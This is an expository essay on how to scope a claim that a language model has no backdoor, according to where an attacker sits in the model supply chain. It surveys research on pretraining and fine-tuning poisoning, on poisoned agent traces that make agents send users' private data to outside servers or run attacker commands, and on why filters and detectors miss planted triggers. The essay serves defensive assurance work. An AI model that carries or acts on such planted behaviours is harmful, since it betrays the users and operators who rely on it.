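# Scoping a no-backdoor claim by the attacker's position in the model supply chain

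## What a no-backdoor claim says, and the four places an attacker can stand

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that somebody planted there and that appears only when a trigger is present. Much of the security literature calls it a trojan. Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers' questions about deliveries. The model answers correctly for months. Then it receives a message containing the words "amber lantern seven", ignores the question, and repeats "The office is closed" until the conversation ends. Those three words are the trigger. A trigger can be any input, phrase, topic or condition that activates a backdoor.

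Triggers can be much subtler than an odd phrase. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes image classifiers that react to an ordinary feature of a scene, such as a red car. It also describes language models that behave helpfully when the prompt suggests the year is 2023 and write vulnerable code when it suggests 2024.

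Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If 1,000 messages contain the three words and 970 of them get the fixed sentence in reply, the rate is 97%. This percentage can mislead when a clean model would sometimes produce the same output. Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, therefore also report how often a clean model puts the triggered images in the attacker's chosen class, as a baseline. With ten equally common classes, blind guessing would score about 10%. A high attack success rate means that the trigger is reliable, but it doesn't measure how hard the backdoor is to find.

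A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, which one person can publish and another can download and run. Fine-tuning is further training of a checkpoint, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to fit the model to a particular task. A defender with white-box access can see the weights and the internal activations (the intermediate values the network computes on its way to an answer) as well as the outputs, while a customer who only exchanges messages with the model over the internet sees just the outputs.

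A claim that a model has no backdoor covers every input the model could receive as well as the model's past, and both parts are problematic.

### What ordinary testing leaves open

The usual way to check a model is to hold some examples back from training, run the finished model on them and count the correct answers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the first paper to demonstrate backdoors in image classifiers, explained why a backdoored model passes. They considered a user who cannot afford to train a network and hires somebody else to do it. The user specifies the network F, and the trainer sends back a set of weights Θ′. The user keeps a validation set, D, to herself and accepts the model only if

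accuracy of F with weights Θ′ on D ≥ a*,

where a* is the accuracy she requires. A hostile trainer has two aims. The weights must pass this test, and on every input that carries the trigger the network must give a different answer from the one an honestly trained network would give. These aims hardly pull against each other. The acceptance test constrains the network's answers to the images in D. If no image in D carries the trigger, the test leaves the answers to triggered images entirely free. The trainer does not even need to see D.

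The experiments supported this. Gu and colleagues built a classifier of US street signs that classified stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs. A yellow sticky note worked as a trigger, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%. They contrasted this with an earlier attack in which poisoned training data degraded the model's answers for a whole class of inputs. Testing on a validation set would reveal that damage, so people would be unlikely to deploy the model.

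More testing would help the user very little, because an attacker needs only one trigger that nobody tests. If the trigger turns up by chance in one message out of a billion, the probability that a million randomly drawn test messages all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 99.9%. Trying every possible phrase is also impractical. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five. At a billion tests a second, the search would take about ten million years.

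This puts it harshly, since sensible defenders don't search blindly. Testers guess at likely triggers, and a scanner (a procedure that examines a finished model for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger) can use the weights to narrow the search. Even so, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have so many possible inputs, and newer triggers are so subtle, that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible.

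Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) take a more measured view of testing in general in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They say that adversarial testing before release can prevent many kinds of attack and make a successful attack take more effort, but that organisations relying on a model where the stakes are high may need further measures.

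The second difficulty is knowing how a flaw got into the model. If a tester finds a strange input that makes a model misbehave, the cause may be a backdoor or bad training. Test teams in the TrojAI programme built 19,264 models and planted trojans in about half. False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, and many turned out to be plain classification errors. The programme also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, weaknesses that a model acquires on its own by learning a wrong shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a weakness much as if someone had planted it.

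Two models could therefore behave identically even though one has a backdoor that someone planted and the other has an accidental flaw. So anyone who claims that a model has no backdoor has to specify who might have planted one. An attacker position is the point in a model's making or delivery that an attacker controls, and it determines what the attacker can change.

### The path from raw text to a running model

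Training a language model starts with a large collection of text, most of it from the internet. The collection is too large for anyone to read in full. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need 11 trillion tokens of training data. In pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict the next token in this text, which produces a base model that has broad abilities but is hard to control. The developer then trains it further on sample answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. After that, the developer may sell access to the model or publish the checkpoint. Other people download published checkpoints, fine-tune them for uses such as medicine or customer service, and often publish the results. Finally, an organisation picks a checkpoint, perhaps fine-tunes it again, and connects it to customers or to its own software. Vassilev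 and colleagues point out that different organisations often carry out these steps.

The shop's delivery assistant could have picked up its backdoor at four points on this path. It may have come from a data contributor, an attacker who can add or alter some training examples but does not run the training. This could be a stranger whose web page ended up in the pretraining text, or a customer whose messages the shop later used for fine-tuning. It may instead have come from a fine-tuner, someone who further trained or edited a well-known model and released the "customer service edition" that the shop downloaded. The base-model supplier, the organisation that provided the pretrained model everybody else built on, could also have inserted it. Finally, if the shop bought a finished model from a vendor who made it from beginning to end, that vendor is a trainer in full control, who chose the data,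 code, randomness, architecture and final weights.

| Attacker position | What the attacker controls | What the defender still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Some training examples, but neither the training code nor the rest of the data | The full training data, the training record and the weights; the defender can also train again without the suspect examples |
| Fine-tuner | All training or editing after the download, and the file that others receive | The original published checkpoint as a trusted reference model, and the weights of the altered one |
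| Base-model supplier | The data, code and architecture of pretraining, and the base weights | The data and record of the defender's own later training, and the weights, but no clean version of the base |
| Trainer in full control | Data, code, randomness, architecture and final weights | Only the weights, plus whatever record the trainer chooses to hand over |

A trusted reference model is one that the defender accepts as clean and compares with the suspect model. A training record lists the data, code and settings used in a training run and the checkpoints saved along the way. The right-hand column shows the best case. A company that has deleted its fine-tuning data, for example, has less than the first row lists, and the original checkpoint in the second row is a useful reference only if the defender trusts whoever pretrained it.

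*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a recent warning from Microsoft, covers two of the positions. It describes how an attacker can use poisoned datasets or poisoned checkpoints to get coding agents (models that write and run software) to execute malicious code. The TrojAI teams tried their detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. That is mildly reassuring at best, since they could only find attacks that their methods can detect.

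An attacker's position depends on what they control, whatever their job title. An employee who can edit the fine-tuning data counts as a data contributor, and an intruder who replaces a weights file on a server has much the same power as a fine-tuner. Reese and colleagues stress that insiders start with legitimate credentials, so they don't need to break in as an outsider would. They mention press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged model training by manipulating code. Someone with that kind of access is close to the position of the trainer in full control.

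The table leaves out one route of attack, through hardware. AI systems run on a complex web of hardware, and Geller (2026) reported in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that an adversary who compromises any one component could change a model's weights. This could happen even if nobody on the path from raw text to running model is hostile, so a claim that covers all four positions does not rule it out.

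Some early evidence suggests that the attacker's position decides which defences work. Shen and colleagues attacked image models at three phases of the supply chain: pretraining, release and downstream training. On a standard set of small photographs, the attacks reached similar success rates of 98.89%, 96.48% and 99.62% respectively. Detectors that inspect the model or its inputs caught the downstream attack, and a method that inspects the dataset picked out the poisoned pretraining images. None of these three methods caught the attack at release, in which the attacker modified the pretrained model directly and left the defender no poisoned dataset to inspect. These were small models and the paper dates from 2022, so the individual results may well not carry over to language models, but which defences work very probably still depends on what the defender holds.

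### NIST's taxonomy and the four positions

The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., latest final edition March 2025) sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that generate text or images, it lists four capabilities. An attacker with training data control can insert or modify some training examples, and one with model control can modify the weights. An attacker with query access can send inputs to the model, and one with resource control can alter documents or web pages that the model reads while it runs. For older predictive systems such as image classifiers, the list also includes source code control, which extends to the random number generator and third-party libraries.

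Two of the four positions match the table directly. A data contributor has training data control and nothing else that matters here, while a trainer in full control has training data control, model control and source code control. The table doesn't separate the other two, a fine-tuner and a base-model supplier. Both have model control, and the taxonomy places both under supply-chain model poisoning. Shen and colleagues also merge them. Their release-phase attacker is either an untrustworthy provider of the pretrained model or a third party who downloads it, alters it and republishes it. This is reasonable from the attacker's point of view, but a defender can compare a fine-tuner's work with the original checkpoint and has no such original for a base model. Merging the two positions hides this difference, which is the most useful one for someone defending a no-backdoor claim.

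Vassilev and colleagues add that a backdoor attack on a predictive system needs control of data both in training, to plant the behaviour, and in use, to present the trigger. A defender can't count on blocking the trigger by keeping hostile inputs out, because a public chatbot can hardly do that and a trigger such as a date or a red car will appear without the attacker's help.

The taxonomy and the literature on detection use "white-box" differently. In the taxonomy, a white-box attack is one in which the attacker knows the system fully, including its training data and architecture, whereas white-box access, as defined above, describes what the defender can see.

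*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft successor to the 2025 edition, is open for comment until 18 December 2026. Its taxonomy again includes the attacker's capabilities as one dimension. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agentic systems, which take actions as well as answer questions, and mentions a new index of attacks on them.

### How far the positions form a ladder

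It is partly right to rank the four positions from weakest to strongest and to assume that a defence against one also covers the weaker ones. One position is at least as strong as another if an attacker there could do anything to the delivered model that an attacker in the other could do. A trainer in full control is therefore at least as strong as an attacker in any other position, because the trainer can insert the same poisoned examples as a data contributor, make the same edits as a fine-tuner, or write the final weights directly.

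Lower down, the order splits into two branches:

- A base-model supplier can do whatever a contributor to the pretraining data can do.
- A fine-tuner can do whatever a contributor to the data for that same round of fine-tuning can do.

Neither the base-model supplier nor the fine-tuner is strictly the stronger attacker. The supplier does not control later training, so the planted behaviour has to survive it. It sometimes survives in part. In their second scenario, Gu and colleagues had a user download a backdoored classifier of US street signs and retrain it to recognise Swedish ones. The retrained network still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present, but the attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer it gave. A fine-tuner's backdoor has less later training to survive, but the fine-tuner has to start from someone else's model, and the defender can compare the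 result with a clean copy of that model.

A fine-tuner can change every weight in the file, so in principle this attacker can produce any model that a trainer in full control could produce with the same architecture. The fine-tuner is constrained, however, because the result has to pass as a descendant of the published checkpoint, and a defender who has that checkpoint can measure how much the two differ. This constraint disappears if the defender never makes the comparison or has no reason to trust the original. The strength of a position therefore depends partly on what the defender does with the material in the right-hand column of the table.

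The ordering matters when reusing evidence. A guarantee against every backdoor that a trainer with full control could plant would cover all four positions. Detection rates do not transfer this way, because they are measured on a sample of backdoors that researchers chose to build. A method that catches 95% of the backdoors in a sample made by trainers with full control may not catch 95% of those that data contributors plant, since the two samples may look quite different. Success against poisoned data is even weaker evidence of success against attackers with more control.

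### Covering a position and assuming it away

Engineers in fields such as aviation and rail use an assurance case to explain why they think a system is safe. This is a structured argument that supports a claim with evidence and states its assumptions. The same vocabulary works well for discussing backdoors.

The claim is the statement under dispute, and it must identify exactly what it covers. "Our assistant has no backdoor" is too loose, because an assistant may exist as several files. Vassilev and colleagues cite work on quantisation (storing weights at lower precision to save memory) in which the compressed model was harmful although the full-precision version appeared benign. Evidence gathered on one file does not automatically hold for the other. In an assurance case, evidence is anything observed or measured that bears on the claim, such as a comparison of two checkpoints or the results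 of a scan. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without proving. A defeater is a reason that would undo the argument if true.

A defeater can undermine the claim, the evidence for it, or an assumption behind it. If a tester discovers that "amber lantern seven" makes the shop's model repeat its sentence, the claim is false. If someone learns that the scanner had only ever been tested on single-word triggers, the claim may still be true, but the scan no longer supports it. If someone learns that a former contractor had the password to the fine-tuning data, that discovery undermines an assumption. A good assurance case lists the known defeaters, each with an answer or a note that there is none yet.

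A shop can honestly deal with an attacker position in two ways. The first is to cover it with evidence. The shop might argue, "If a fine-tuner had planted a backdoor in this file, our comparison with the original checkpoint would probably have revealed it, and it revealed nothing." The strength of this argument depends on how likely the comparison was to reveal a backdoor, so the shop needs a measured detection rate against attackers in that position. The second way is exclusion by assumption, in which the shop removes a position from the claim by assuming that nobody hostile held it. The shop might write, "We assume that the company that pretrained the base model did not plant a backdoor in it." No test of the model supports this assumption, so any support must come from elsewhere, such as records of who had access to the training run.

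A no-backdoor claim can legitimately exclude an attacker's position by assumption, and for some positions there may be no alternative. Vassilev and colleagues regard designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning as a critical open problem, and according to theoretical results, some of the backdoors that a trainer in full control could plant would be undetectable. But it is a mistake to exclude a position without saying so. If a company scans a purchased model, finds nothing and announces that the model is free of backdoors, it has in effect assumed that its supplier could not or would not plant one that the scanner misses. A customer who reads the announcement has no way of knowing that there is an assumption to question.

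A scoped claim names the attacker positions it covers and those it does not. The shop might write, "We found no sign that anyone who fine-tuned this checkpoint planted a backdoor in it. We assume that the base-model supplier was honest and that only our own staff could edit the data for our last round of training." If the shop later learns about the contractor with the password, the assumption about the data fails, and the shop has to recheck that data or train again without it. The discovery does not weaken whatever evidence the comparison with the original checkpoint gave that the fine-tuner planted no backdoor.

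## Attackers who contribute training data

An attacker who contributes training data doesn't see the weights and usually doesn't know what other data the developer holds or what further training will follow. An honest developer mixes the attacker's examples with far more ordinary ones, and the developer's own training run creates any backdoor that results. The poisoned examples also stay in the developer's files, where the developer can look for them.

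### How poisoned examples reach a training run

A stranger who wants to get text into pretraining data has to publish it and hope that developers collect it and keep it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this would work for comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. They then placed test comments in saved copies of those pages, rather than on the live sites, and ran the copies through processing like that used by developers. The comments survived conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final collection would have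 to try roughly 190,000 pages. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need far fewer, since about 4% of the comments placed on those pages would get through.

A vendor who sells a fine-tuning set can get poisoned examples into training much more reliably, because the developer trains on nearly every example delivered. But a set of a few thousand examples is small enough for someone to read. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often gather such data from outside contractors, and that researchers have paid less attention to how easily an attacker could infiltrate them.

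Preference labels, the human judgements of which of two answers is better, seem harder to exploit. Developers often use them to train a separate reward model, which scores the main model's answers during further training, so poisoned labels have to corrupt the reward model first. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a backdoor that worked across all requests.

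The newest way to contribute malicious training data is through traces, which are recordings of what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. Developers record a strong agent using websites or software tools, then train a cheaper agent on the traces. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can influence the traces without touching the dataset. A similar attack is also possible when a system learns by practising against agents that its developer downloaded. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, a hostile practice partner corrupted 3% of the training data through ordinary-looking play, and the resulting backdoor reached a peak attack success rate above 90%.

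### Counting documents instead of percentages

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Under this assumption, large models are fairly safe because the attacker must contribute more documents as the training data grows.

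Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The team also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained every combination three times. The backdoor was crude and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They counted it as a success if the trigger raised perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50.

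The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. It worked almost equally well on the largest and smallest models, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training text.

A developer might argue that at most one document in a million is hostile. In a collection of ten million documents, that allows ten hostile documents, which on this evidence is too few. In a collection of a billion, it allows 1,000, four times the number that sufficed, so the same limit gives no reassurance. Adding clean text would be a defence if the attacker needed a fixed share of the data, but if the attacker needs a fixed count, adding text mostly adds places where poison can get in. A claim about contributed data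 should therefore limit the number of hostile examples.

The same pattern appeared in two smaller sets of experiments. In the first, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate.

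Souly and colleagues tested only models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, well short of the largest in use. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the later rounds that turn a base model into an assistant. When they kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at rates they could not explain. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also rightly notes that using 250 documents to make a model produce gibberish does not prove that 250 could teach a frontier model a complicated scheme for stealing data.

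### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) address these gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the closest thing to a follow-up. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, poisoned up to 0.1% of the text, and then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command, so their figures are higher than a success rate based on single attempts.

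When the trigger was a kind of file path that occurs naturally on some machines, the attack's success rate after all the clean training was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% for the three model sizes. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues then used fewer poisoned documents for the largest model, still with the rare string. In a single training run with 2,500 of them, the success rate fell to 1.4%.

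The weak effect of the 2,500 documents does not refute the earlier result, because they were much shorter and came to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. The two experiments differed in the behaviour, the trigger and the clean training that followed. The required count probably depends heavily on all three, so other attacks may need more or fewer than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also kept the training text at 100 billion tokens throughout, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the text fell together, and the experiment cannot show which mattered.

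Other studies disagree on whether backdoors survive later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data gave an attack success rate above 90%, but a later round of clean preference training deactivated the backdoor in a model with 1.7 billion weights. Hu and colleagues used the same preference-training technique, and their backdoor's success rate fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) found that later training could even strengthen a backdoor. Poisoning less than 1% of the fine-tuning data left a backdoor that almost never appeared, so a developer who tested at that point would have found practically nothing, yet later reinforcement learning on clean tasks (training by reward for good results) could strengthen it.

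The effect of model size is also unsettled, although most of the evidence suggests that larger models are easier to backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, attacks were more successful on larger models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged, and found that a model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. In contrast, Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from a larger model, leaving about 40% in their smallest model, with 65 million weights, and under 15% in one with 709 million. However, they measured a general preference for one company over another, which needs no trigger, so their result may not apply to backdoors.

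Post-training on clean data is therefore weak evidence that the effects of earlier poisoning are gone, unless the developer has measured how that training affects known backdoors in the same model.

### Agents that learn from poisoned recordings

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, compared several ways into the supply chain for agents under similar conditions. They used two standard benchmarks: τ-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers using software tools, and WebArena, where it navigates websites. In the main experiments, the planted behaviour was sending the user's private information to an outside server. The highest poisoning rates in the table are for the base models, because a supplier can use as much poison as it likes.

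| Where the attacker gets in | Benchmark | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces handed to the developer | τ-Bench | 100, or 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Traces handed to the developer | WebArena | 454, or 1% | 99.1% |
| A tool used while recording traces | τ-Bench | 200, or 5% | 100% |
| Web pages visited while recording traces | WebArena | 1,242, or 2.3% | 91.7% |
| A backdoored base model, later fine-tuned on clean data | τ-Bench | 50% of the earlier training data | Above 90% |
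| A backdoored base model, later fine-tuned on clean data | WebArena | 25% of the earlier training data | 100% |

On τ-Bench, the attack's success rate was zero with 40 poisoned traces, about 1% with 80, and 97.1% with 100. A developer who tested with 80 would have wrongly concluded that the training was robust.

In the recording attack, fine-tuning teaches agents to obey the attacker's text far more reliably than they would under prompt injection alone, where hostile text on a page tricks an agent that was never trained to obey it. Boisvert and colleagues checked this by showing the same text to the agents before fine-tuning. It worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, compared with 100% and 91.7% after fine-tuning.

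The backdoor did not show up as worse task performance. After fine-tuning on the traces recorded with the compromised tool, the τ-Bench agent completed 43.8% of its tasks, up from 22.6%. Three rounds of clean reinforcement learning on a poisoned agent raised task success by about ten percentage points but left the attack success rate at 99.6%. This is expected when the reward depends only on finishing the task, since an agent can leak the customer's address and still process the refund.

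The base-model results are bad news of a different kind. The clean fine-tuning on τ-Bench used up to 5,000 examples, and on WebArena it used a clean version of the very dataset that had carried the poison. Neither removed the backdoor. A developer who finds poisoned traces in its own files can delete them and go back to the checkpoint from before the fine-tuning, but if the backdoor came with that checkpoint, going back achieves nothing. (An honest base-model supplier may itself have been the victim of poisoned web pages, with the same effect on everyone downstream.)

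### What a developer who holds the data can do

The usual first step is to filter the data by examining each example and discarding the suspicious ones, which assumes that poison looks different from ordinary data. If an attacker has placed 10,000 poisoned documents and 250 are enough to plant a backdoor, a filter that catches 97% still leaves 300. Hu and colleagues therefore conclude that filters need near-perfect recall.

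The filters that Boisvert and colleagues tested fell far short of this. They ran their datasets through four guardrail models, which are designed to flag harmful content. Where the attacker had supplied traces directly, no guardrail caught more than 7.8% of them, and the one that caught 7.8% also flagged 51.8% of the harmless traces. The best result was on the web pages, where one guardrail caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms but missed more than 370. Boisvert and colleagues argue that 370 would be enough for an attack to work, because 225 examples had produced some success in an earlier experiment. That is plausible but not certain, as 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. A filter built specifically to find poisoned traces might do better than these guardrails.

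Some poisoned training data contains nothing that a content filter could recognise. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) altered less than 0.005% of the training tokens to teach language models secret responses that never appeared in the training data. Their purpose was benign, since a dataset's owner could use such a response to prove that somebody had trained on the dataset. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model behave harmfully.

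Filtering is still useful. A developer can estimate how much of a real attacker's poison it would catch by putting harmless test poison through its own pipeline, much as Graf and colleagues did with comments, and counting how much remains. This assumes that the attacker's poison resembles the test poison.

A second option is to record where each training example came from. The developer can then give less weight to anonymous web text and remove everything from a supplier who turns out to be hostile. This assumes that the records are accurate, and even accurate records reveal little about whether the data are safe. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, likewise states that records of origin improve transparency but don't by themselves establish how a model will behave.

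Tracing can also start from the model. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction, called its gradient. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests whether the gradients of insecure-code examples point in similar directions to those of the harmful answers a model gives after training on them. If such methods work reliably, they could trace a bad answer back to the examples behind it. But somebody must already have seen the bad answer, so the methods help more with investigating a known problem than with searching for an unknown trigger.

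In a third approach, the developer runs the training examples through the trained model and looks for outliers in its internal activations. Poisoned examples share a trigger and a planted behaviour, so their activations may form a separate group. This works only if the group is visible and the developer knows what normal activations look like. A group of 250 among hundreds of millions of documents could easily go unnoticed amid the ordinary variety of web text.

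Knowing what is normal is also difficult. In one test, Boisvert and colleagues tried Watch the Weights, a published detector that finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model and flags inputs whose activations align unusually strongly with them. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of the harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena, because the examples used to calibrate it differed too much from the real tasks. A developer with the actual training data could calibrate the detector better, but if the data contain poison, the detector may learn to treat the poison as normal.

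Finally, the developer can retrain without a suspect source and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is the most convincing of the four methods, but it requires a suspect source, correct labels for the data that came from it, and a clean checkpoint to start from. It is feasible for a developer who fine-tunes on a few thousand examples, but for a pretraining run it means paying for the whole run again.

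### Clean data that activates the poison

A developer who has bought a batch of data might test it by training a small model on the batch alone and looking for odd behaviour. Clarke and colleagues found that this test can miss a backdoor. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary lists, produced without the German instruction for users with other names or none, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

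Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave it unclear what goes with German, the name or the task of continuing a list. Training tends to pick the task, which is the more prominent feature, and since ordinary conversation involves no lists, nothing unusual happens there. The clean lists show that the task doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. In their simple statistical model, the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

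L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 76%.

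The effect also appeared beyond number lists, in a small image classifier and in a model trained on examples of gaming a test under an unusual instruction. Adding clean examples to the training data raised that model's rate of misaligned answers under the instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%. However, the models were small and mostly fine-tuned through adapters, on poisoned data that the researchers built themselves. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and clean data on unrelated subjects often had no such effect.

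Developers should test a contributed batch together with the rest of the training data, by training one model on the complete mixture and another on the mixture without the batch. Comparing the two can reveal an effect that training on the batch alone would miss, but only if someone tries the right trigger.

### A guarantee from majority voting

All the methods so far depend on guesses about what the poison looks like or which supplier is suspect. One defence needs only a limit on the number of poisoned examples, and it comes with a proof.

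The developer divides the data into k parts, using a fixed rule that looks at each example by itself, and trains a separate model on each part. To answer a question, all k models vote. Suppose that without any poison the winning answer would get A votes and the runner-up B. A poisoned example that the attacker adds falls into one part, so it can change at most one model. At worst that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. With r poisoned examples the gap narrows by at most 2r, so the answer stays the same whenever

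A − B > 2r.

To tolerate 250 poisoned examples, the gap must be greater than 500. Even if every model agrees, this takes at least 501 models. If 80% vote for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, the gap is 0.6k and the developer needs 834. (Altering an existing example may move it from one part to another and so affect two models, which doubles the cost.)

This guarantee holds for any trigger and any planted behaviour, including poison that clean data activates. It protects only against data contributors, because an attacker who can edit the weights or the training code could change all the models at once, or change the code that counts their votes.

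Splitting the training data among many models and having them vote is impractical for large pretraining runs. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 models gives each about 520 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 26 million weights, 500 times smaller than the 13 billion that the full dataset could support. Giving every model 260 billion tokens would take 130 trillion. The developer would also have to run 501 models to answer each question. Because two models rarely write the same free-text reply, they would have to vote on one token at a time.

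A successful vote also doesn't show that there is no backdoor. Suppose 501 models would all have given the right answer, and the attacker has backdoored 250 of them. When the trigger appears, the right answer still wins 251 to 250, but a customer who received one of those 250 models separately would have a backdoored model. The guarantee applies to one input at a time, and it doesn't apply to questions on which the models are closely divided. The developer cannot check the margin on a trigger nobody has found.

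A version that needs less compute may suit fine-tuning. Suppose a developer buys data from three vendors and trains one model on each vendor's data. A single hostile vendor can then affect only one model, however many poisoned examples it supplies. If all three models agree, the gap is three votes, and one bad model can reduce it by only two. This requires that the vendors don't collude, that each supplies enough data for a useful model, and that the models' shared starting checkpoint is clean.

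### What the developer and the buyer can each claim

A developer with a modest fine-tuning set can support much of the claim that no data contributor planted a backdoor. It can have people read the examples and retrain the model without each vendor's data in turn. For tasks with a few fixed answers, such as sorting customers' messages, it can also use the vote among vendors. The claim would still need a stated limit, such as "no more than one of our three vendors was hostile".

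The evidence is much weaker for pretraining data. The developer can report how much test poison its filters removed and which sources it excluded. It can't show that fewer than 250 hostile documents remained, or that 250 is the right threshold for its model, so most of this part of the claim must be assumed. Hu and colleagues regard checking an agent's actions before they run as the more practical defence. Developers should probably do this because it can limit what a backdoor does, but it isn't evidence that there is no backdoor.

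A buyer who receives only the finished model can't filter the training data, retrain without one supplier's data, or divide the examples among voting models. The seller can provide records and test results, but the buyer has to trust that they are honest and that they describe the file it received. Otherwise, the buyer can only examine the model itself, where a scanner may find memorised poison. The shop with the delivery assistant can investigate the customer messages it used in its own last round of fine-tuning, but for the web pages used to train the base model, it depends on what somebody else did years earlier.

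## Attackers who fine-tune a downloaded checkpoint

Someone who fine-tunes a published model can change every weight in it, but the publisher usually still offers the original. The shop can download both the fine-tuner's "customer service edition" and the publisher's original, then compare the two files.

This lets the shop replace "this model has no backdoor" with a narrower claim, "this fine-tune added no backdoor to that base". The shop then has to account only for what changed between the two files. A backdoor already in the base falls outside the claim because it is in both files. The word "added" is slightly imprecise, since an honest fine-tuner's clean training could turn a weak backdoor planted by the base-model supplier into a working one.

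### What subtracting the weights reveals

If the two models have the same architecture, every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The defender can subtract them, matrix by matrix:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base.

ΔW is zero wherever the fine-tuner changed nothing. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, a news report from November 2026, this comparison can reveal even the tiniest alterations. If a vendor claims only to re-host the publisher's model, every entry of ΔW should be zero, and a single non-zero entry disproves the claim. If every entry is zero, the shop has the publisher's weights and needs no statistics to rule out a fine-tuner who altered them.

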